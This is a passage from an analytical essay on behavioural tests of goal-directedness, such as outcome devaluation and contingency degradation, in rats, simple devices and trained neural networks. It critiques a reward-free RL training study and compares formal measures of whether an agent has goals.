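All six models improved without rewards and ended slightly ahead of those rewarded throughout. Results were more mixed for two vision-language models that operated computer and phone screens. On one test of finding items on a screen, the smaller model rose from 62.2% to 71.8% without rewards, while the larger fell from 78.4% to 77.3%. Both then finished ahead of counterparts rewarded throughout, the smaller by 0.2 points and the larger by 1.8.

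The two-stage models' final advantage in mathematics is too small to be strong evidence. It is largest for Qwen 1.5B, at 3.1 points, and most of that comes from solving five more problems in total across two contests of 30 and 40 problems. The scores are also the best averages each model reached, and choosing the best result afterwards favours lucky ones. Xiong and colleagues list 500 steps for each kind of training, so the two-stage models may have trained for twice as long.

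A bigger difficulty is that the "unrewarded" training strengthens whatever the model happens to write. With no rewards, the GRPO advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing, so Xiong and colleagues set the advantage to 1 for every response. This training has more in common with Thorndike's law that repetition strengthens a response than with exploring a maze.

Strengthening everything equally should also cancel out on average. Suppose that a model gives answer X 70% of the time and answer Y 30% of the time. In the usual units, each X raises the model's tendency to give X by 0.3, and each Y lowers it by 0.7. The expected change is

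0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

But their formula also divides the effect of each response by its length. If X takes 200 words and Y takes 100, the expected change becomes

0.7 × 0.3 / 200 − 0.3 × 0.7 / 100 ≈ −0.001

and the model drifts towards Y, the shorter answer. (This leaves out the limits that the method places on each update.) The unrewarded phase thus contains a small hidden reward for brevity, just as Blodgett's critics suspected that escape from the maze had rewarded his rats. It might even help, because the experimenters cut responses off at a fixed length and a shorter answer is more likely to be finished in time. Comparing the length of the responses before and after this phase would show whether it matters.

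Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that training of this kind improves performance, but it assumes most of what needs explaining, namely that the responses the model favours more than an earlier copy of itself did are also better. Llama 8B went from 23.0% to 64.4% on grade-school maths problems without any information about which answers were right. This gain looks more like a change in how the model presents its answers than new knowledge of arithmetic.

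The timing also differs from Tolman's experiment, where the late-fed rats improved mostly after the food arrived. Llama 8B made about 40% of its total gain before any reward, so much of its learning was not latent. Final scores also can't show how fast it improved once rewards began. A closer copy of the experiment would let one model explore a text maze with no goal while an identical copy explored a different maze for just as long. Both would then find a reward in the first maze once, and the experimenter would compare their next runs.

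## Is sensitivity to outcome value the cleanest behavioural test of having a goal?

Sensitivity to outcome value is probably the cleanest behavioural evidence that an agent acts for the sake of a particular outcome. It is less reliable as a test of whether the agent has any goal, because it can give both false positives and false negatives.

### The argument for devaluation

The case for the test rests on three premises:

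1. A goal-directed action depends on what its outcome is currently worth to the agent.
2. A habit does not, because the situation triggers it whatever its outcome is worth.
3. The test changes the outcome's value while the situation and the action's history stay the same.

If all three are true, a drop in the action at the start of the test shows that the action was not purely a habit. To conclude that it was goal-directed, we also have to assume that every action is either habitual or goal-directed.

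The first two premises are nearly definitions. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* adds that an agent may know what its action causes and what the outcome is worth, and still fail to combine the two. The third premise is a claim about each experiment, and it is false if, for example, making a rat averse to pellets also makes the lever less attractive.

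Devaluation has a clear advantage over watching an agent succeed. In *Cognitive ethology* (1983), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett considers an animal that seems to have the goal of escaping from leopards. If it makes the same climbing movements whenever it encounters a certain smell, and the smell usually comes from leopards, then the rule "at this smell, climb" covers every escape, and Bennett would drop the goal in favour of this simpler rule. To test for the goal, an observer has to find cases where the animal gets other evidence of leopards or needs a different movement to get away. If it still escapes, the goal covers a class of events that no single stimulus-response rule covers, which justifies explaining the behaviour by the goal.

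A devaluation test separates the two explanations without changing the sights and smells. Only the goal hypothesis predicts that a rat will press less as soon as the lever returns, even though the rat has not been in that situation since the outcome lost its value.

The test also helps with a general problem in inferring desires from behaviour. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, points out that an animal might climb a tree because it wants warmth and thinks there is a fire up there, or because it wants food and thinks the treetop is edible. An observer who can choose a new belief and desire for every action can explain any behaviour without being able to predict it. Bennett therefore proposes assuming that desires change slowly unless something observable, such as a large meal, changes them. When experimenters use satiety to devalue a food, they supply the meal, so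 they know when the desire should have changed and in which direction.

### Passing without a goal

Schulz and Scheuber warn that devaluation tasks are simple and that an agent can solve a simple task in many ways, so behaviour alone constrains the explanation very little. A lookup table shows how little an agent may need. Suppose a designer gives a robot these instructions:

| What the robot detects | Lever | Chain |
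|---|---|---|
| Low on pellets, low on sugar | Press | Pull |
| Full of pellets, low on sugar | Leave | Pull |
| Low on pellets, full of sugar | Press | Leave |
| Full of both | Leave | Leave |

If the robot fills up on pellets, it stops pressing the lever and keeps pulling the chain, as Colwill and Rescorla's rats did after one of their foods lost its value. But the table doesn't record that pressing brings pellets. If the lever and the chain swapped foods, the robot would keep following the same instructions.

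A thermostat passes the test in the same way. When someone turns down the setting, it stops heating a room it would otherwise have heated. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss Daniel Dennett's view that a thermostat is the simplest artefact we can usefully describe in terms of goals. They explain that "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. If we accept that thermostats have goals, then passing the test would tell us much less about a rat than psychologists usually assume.

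A successor-representation learner also passes when only rewards change, but it fails when the route to an outcome changes. This is a weaker counterexample, because the learner represents outcomes separately from their values. Whether it has a goal depends on whether we think having one requires being able to find a new route to the outcome.

### How a habit can imitate planning

An agent can also learn a table like the one the robot's designer wrote, as Akam and colleagues showed in simulations of the two-step task. In their simplified version, action A leads to state a on 80% of trials and to state b on the rest, and action B has the reverse probabilities. One state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these reward probabilities swap every 50 trials.

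The "reward-as-cue" agent chooses by what happened on the last trial. That trial ended in state a or state b, with or without a reward, and the agent learns a response to each of the four combinations by ordinary model-free learning. It chooses action A after a reward in state a or no reward in state b, and action B otherwise. It never predicts where an action will lead, and once it has learned the four responses, it need not update them when the rewards swap. Yet its choices show the pattern that researchers take as the sign of planning.

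The rule works quite well, too. Wherever the agent ended up, the last result points to the better action 80% of the time. The better action earns a reward on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of trials and the worse one on 32%, so the agent should be rewarded on

0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 ≈ 61%

of trials, or slightly fewer because of the swaps. In the simulations, the planner earned rewards on 64.9% of trials and a standard model-free agent on 59.4%. A more sophisticated agent, which used several past trials to infer which state was better, did about as well as the planner.

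Even the standard model-free agent can look like a planner. It ignores the route by which a reward arrived, but in the simplified task its choices still seemed to depend on the route. Planners tend to repeat a choice after a reward by the common route or a failure by the rare one. These two results make up 80% of trials after a correct choice and only 20% after an incorrect one. The model-free agent is more often correct when it already strongly prefers one action, and then it is likely to repeat that action anyway. When Akam and colleagues added a term to their analysis for whether the choice had been correct, the planning pattern disappeared in the model-free agent but remained in the real planner.

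These findings are a bigger problem for the two-step task than for devaluation, which Akam and colleagues call the traditional gold standard for showing that an agent predicts specific outcomes. An agent can learn the right response to each change in value only if the changes keep happening. The pattern becomes apparent only after many changes, so Akam and colleagues doubt that people learn such rules in the two-step task's usual 200 or so trials. In a standard devaluation experiment, the pellets lose their value once, and the rat has never practised pressing for pellets it dislikes. If an experimenter devalues the same outcome many times, the rat could learn such a rule.

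With enough data, researchers can also distinguish the imitators from the planner by fitting models of each to their choices. Akam and colleagues did this with 100,000 simulated trials per agent, but they caution that real experiments are much smaller and that a real subject may mix several strategies.

### Combinations the agent has never met

An experimenter can make it less plausible that an agent relies on a lookup table by testing new combinations of outcome values. If the agent can obtain ten foods and each can be good, neutral or bad, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. An agent that has trained on 1,000 of them and does well on a random sample of the others can't be looking up a separate response for each combination.

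An animal that is sensitive to outcome value might still be combining behaviours rather than goals. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, illustrate the difference with an imagined rat that has separately learned two paths to a big cheese, one by way of a small blue cheese and the other by way of a small pink one. If the rat averages the two paths, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. A rat that combined the goals would plan a path that collects all three.

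A stricter devaluation test would use a new combination of values for which the best action is one the agent has never had reason to choose. For example, an agent could first explore three corridors without reward. The left one contains a coin, the right one contains a gem, and the middle one contains 0.6 of each on average. The agent then trains under two sets of values. When only coins are worth 1, it should go left, and when only gems are worth 1, it should go right. In the test, both are worth 1 for the first time. An agent that mixes its old responses will go left or right and get 1, while an agent that works out what each corridor is now worth will take the middle one and get 1.2 on average.

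A learner that has stored what each corridor contains would also pass, even if it cannot plan a longer route. Passing the test therefore rules out tables and mixtures of old responses, but does not show that the learner can plan.

No finite set of tests can rule out that an agent is using a lookup table that happens to contain every right answer. This is unlikely for a trained agent, because training would not have filled in the correct responses to combinations the agent never met, but it is more likely for an agent whose designer expected the test.

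### Having a goal and failing

A chess program that searches for checkmate is a very clear case of goal-directed behaviour. It finds new ways to win in positions no one has played before. But nothing that happens during a game lowers the value it assigns to checkmate, and if a programmer rewrote it to avoid checkmate, the result would arguably be a different agent with a different goal.

This is consistent with the first premise, because the program might still play differently if checkmate were worth less to it. But the experimenter cannot lower that value without replacing the goal. An agent whose final goal is fixed in its weights can therefore keep acting as before because the treatment did not change what it values.

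The experimenter can also devalue the wrong thing, as could easily happen with the agent that runs past the coin in CoinRun. In other cases the procedure may not lower the outcome's value at all, as seems to have happened with food in some experiments on people. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a researcher who makes hungry rats thirsty, sees no change in how hard they work for sugar solution, and wrongly concludes that they had no goal. The rats may never have drunk the solution while thirsty.

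An agent may also plan at one level and act out of habit at another. Someone who decides to drive to work may follow a familiar series of turns out of habit. If one of the roads becomes unpleasant, they may still turn into it, but if they hear that the office has closed, they stay at home. Their behaviour would therefore look habitual if an experimenter devalued the road and goal-directed if the experimenter devalued the office. Akam and colleagues use a similar journey to show how planning can turn into a stored rule, such as taking one route in the rush hour and another at other times.

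Excusing every failure like this risks making claims about animal goals untestable. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff argued that an action might fail the tests and still result from beliefs and desires. Heyes and Dickinson replied by asking how anyone could distinguish such an action from one that did not. People are also tempted to explain the behaviour of sunflowers by what they want, and Heyes and Dickinson think that no account of animal goals is credible until its supporters can say what would count as evidence against a goal. An experimenter who attributes a failure to a fixed goal or a habitual subroutine should therefore predict some other change in behaviour and check for it.

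### A useless means or a worthless end

An agent with a fixed end can still respond when a means to that end stops being useful. The value of a means is roughly

value of the means = P(end | means) × value of the end

Suppose a key opens a chest 90% of the time and the chest is worth 10, so the key is worth 9. If the lock is changed and the key works only 10% of the time, the key is worth 1. If the key still works 90% of the time but the chest is now worth only 1, the key is worth 0.9. The agent should lose interest in the key about equally in both cases.

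The experimenter can tell the cases apart by providing another way to open the chest, such as a lever. An agent should use the lever if it still values the chest and ignore the lever if it doesn't.

Watching an agent in its usual surroundings won't settle whether it is after an end or an intermediate result that leads to it. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure goal-directedness by how well a goal predicts the agent's actions. They prove that when an agent's actions affect an end only through some intermediate result, the agent appears at least as directed towards that result, which they call a "pseudo-terminal goal", as towards the end. An experimenter has to break the link between the two to find out which one matters to the agent.

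Arghal and colleagues tested a language-model agent in a grid, where it sometimes collected a key when there was no door to open. This is evidence that an agent can still pursue a means that is no longer useful. Because the agent nearly always went on to reach the goal square, which had kept its value, the behaviour is not evidence that it had no goal.

A rat may want pellets for their own sake, or only as a means to something else, such as a pleasant taste or relief from hunger. In the second case, illness after eating pellets changes what pellets lead to, but not what the rat ultimately wants. An ordinary devaluation test can show that pellets matter to the rat without showing whether they matter for their own sake.

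### Changing what the action causes

Devaluation mainly addresses the desire criterion, whereas contingency degradation, which adds free outcomes, addresses the belief criterion. Obstacle and rerouting tests, which block an agent's usual path to see whether it finds another, also address the belief criterion because they change how the agent can reach the outcome but not the outcome's value.

Researchers differ over whether one test is enough. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* defines goal-directed behaviour by both devaluation and contingency degradation. *Controlling one's world*, a study of marmosets, used degradation alone. The monkeys learned two actions to earn two juices, and the experimenters then gave them free juice. The experimenters classed the monkeys as goal-directed if they responded less when the free juice matched the one they were earning than when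 it was different. This comparison helps rule out the possibility that any free juice would have made the monkeys less willing to work.

An agent can also pass a contingency degradation test without being goal-directed, because if it stays in the situation while the free outcomes arrive, it can gradually learn that doing nothing brings just as much reward. Behaviour can also be a poor guide to knowledge. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* measured both people's behaviour and how strongly they thought action and outcome were linked, and found that the two could diverge in people with the disorder.

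The best design tests the same subjects with both outcome devaluation and contingency degradation. In *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, rats learned to press a lever and push a tilting device. After devaluing one outcome, the experimenters let the rats choose between the two actions, neither of which delivered food during the test. They then retrained the rats, degraded one contingency so that the action no longer made its outcome more likely, and repeated the choice test. A table indexed by hunger could pass the devaluation test, but it would not be expected to change when the contingency was degraded.

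### Are goals in the eye of the beholder?

A more general objection is that no experiment can discover what an agent's goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness has no objective measure. A mouse that runs to cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something to relieve its hunger, or cheese now but not tomorrow. We can add a condition to any goal that fits its behaviour and get a slightly different goal that also fits.

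They think that looking inside the agent does not solve the problem, because two systems can pursue the same goal by completely different internal means. A goal can also depend on facts outside the agent. For example, a mouse may be looking for cheese even if it is aware only of looking for something yellow. They are mainly arguing against Xu and Rivera (2024), who trained classifiers to detect goal-directedness from a network's internals in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*.

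Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Both linear and non-linear classifiers performed at chance. This is a good illustration of how differently networks can store the same ability, but it is weak evidence that goals are undetectable. The tasks used data with different means and variances, so running each network on both sets of data would probably have shown which task it had learned. The experiment also tested only one way of reading weights, and sorting data into two classes is very different from pursuing an outcome.

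In its discussion of reinforcement learning, *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on the frame of reference we choose. It counts a system, such as a thermostat, as an agent if the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adjusts its outputs to pursue that goal. But once we have chosen an action and an outcome, whether the action declines when the outcome loses its value does not depend on the observer.

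Devaluation can also settle some questions about which goal an agent has. Balleine and Dickinson's test with salty and lemon solutions showed that their rats were not working for calories alone. An experimenter could likewise make a mouse averse to cheese but not to other yellow things. Each test rules out some candidate goals. Some will always remain untested, such as a desire for cheese that expires next year, but the same is true of hypotheses in every science. Heyes and Dickinson defend their criteria as practically useful, not as logically conclusive.

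The best reply to Rajcic and Søgaard is that we are justified in ascribing a goal to an agent when doing so predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. They are largely open to this, since they allow that measures of goal-directedness may be useful if researchers state the assumptions behind them and apply them in suitable settings. They still claim that the measures do not reveal an objective property of the agent, but this matters little to someone who needs to know what the agent will do next.

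### What a goal has to predict better than

To say that a description predicts behaviour better, we need a rival description to compare it with. Orseau and colleagues compared two kinds of description of a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. In an "agent" description, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons but sometimes made mistakes. In a "device" description, each move depended only on the triangle's previous move and what was directly in front of it.

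When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device descriptions made its path almost 300 million times as probable as the agent descriptions did. The agent descriptions fit its path better when it went straight to a balloon, by a factor of about 940. They fit better even when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a simple device would rarely have reached it.

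These results depend on how capable the rival devices are. The devices had no record of where they were in the grid, and a device that did could have followed the straight path. Orseau and colleagues also discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, which picks strong moves without searching ahead. They point out that "it wants to win" is a far simpler description of the network than a list of its weights. But if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the same network would still pick moves that gain territory. The goal of winning is a good summary of its moves under the usual rules, but the moves do not depend on the value of winning.

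MacDermott and colleagues' measure has the same limitation. It compares how well a goal predicts an agent's choices with how well random guessing does. When cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, a mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs to the cheese purely out of habit would also score 0.69. Devaluation is an intervention on the system, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones that only happen to fit the behaviour observed so far.

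A fair comparison for a trained network could therefore start by fitting two descriptions to its behaviour before devaluation. One attributes to the network an expectation of which outcomes its actions will produce and a value for each outcome. The other is a goal-free function that maps everything the network receives, including any hunger signal and any memory, to its actions. The experimenter then devalues an outcome and uses both descriptions to predict the network's choices in places it has not revisited.

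In a made-up example, a network takes the route to cheese at 90% of junctions before devaluation. The goal-free description predicts that it still will. The goal description predicts that the figure will fall to 20%. In 100 test choices, the network takes the cheese route 25 times. Measured in bits, the total surprise of these choices is

goal-free: 25 × log₂(1/0.9) + 75 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 253

goal: 25 × log₂(1/0.2) + 75 × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 82

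The goal description saves 171 bits. If we penalize each description by its length, as Orseau and colleagues propose, the goal description still scores better as long as it takes fewer than 171 extra bits to state.

The goal-free description in this example is too easy to rule out because it includes no effect of devaluation. Better alternatives would include a learner that updates its stored responses from the same devaluation experience, and a network whose response to the sight of cheese has weakened. Both might visit visible cheese less often. To distinguish them from the goal description, the test should include junctions where the cheese is out of sight and the routes look alike.

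A complete copy of the network is also a goal-free description, and no goal will predict the network's actions better. Bennett considers a similar case in animals, a physiologist who knows an animal's brain almost perfectly and can predict nearly every movement it makes as it flees a predator. But a slight error in the prediction might leave it unclear whether the animal got a firm grip on a tree or fell. Someone who knew only that the animal wanted to escape could not predict its movements, but could predict that it would do something likely to save it. A goal should therefore be compared with a goal-free description of similar length. If the best one found predicts the network's choices after devaluation just as well, there is no need to mention a goal.
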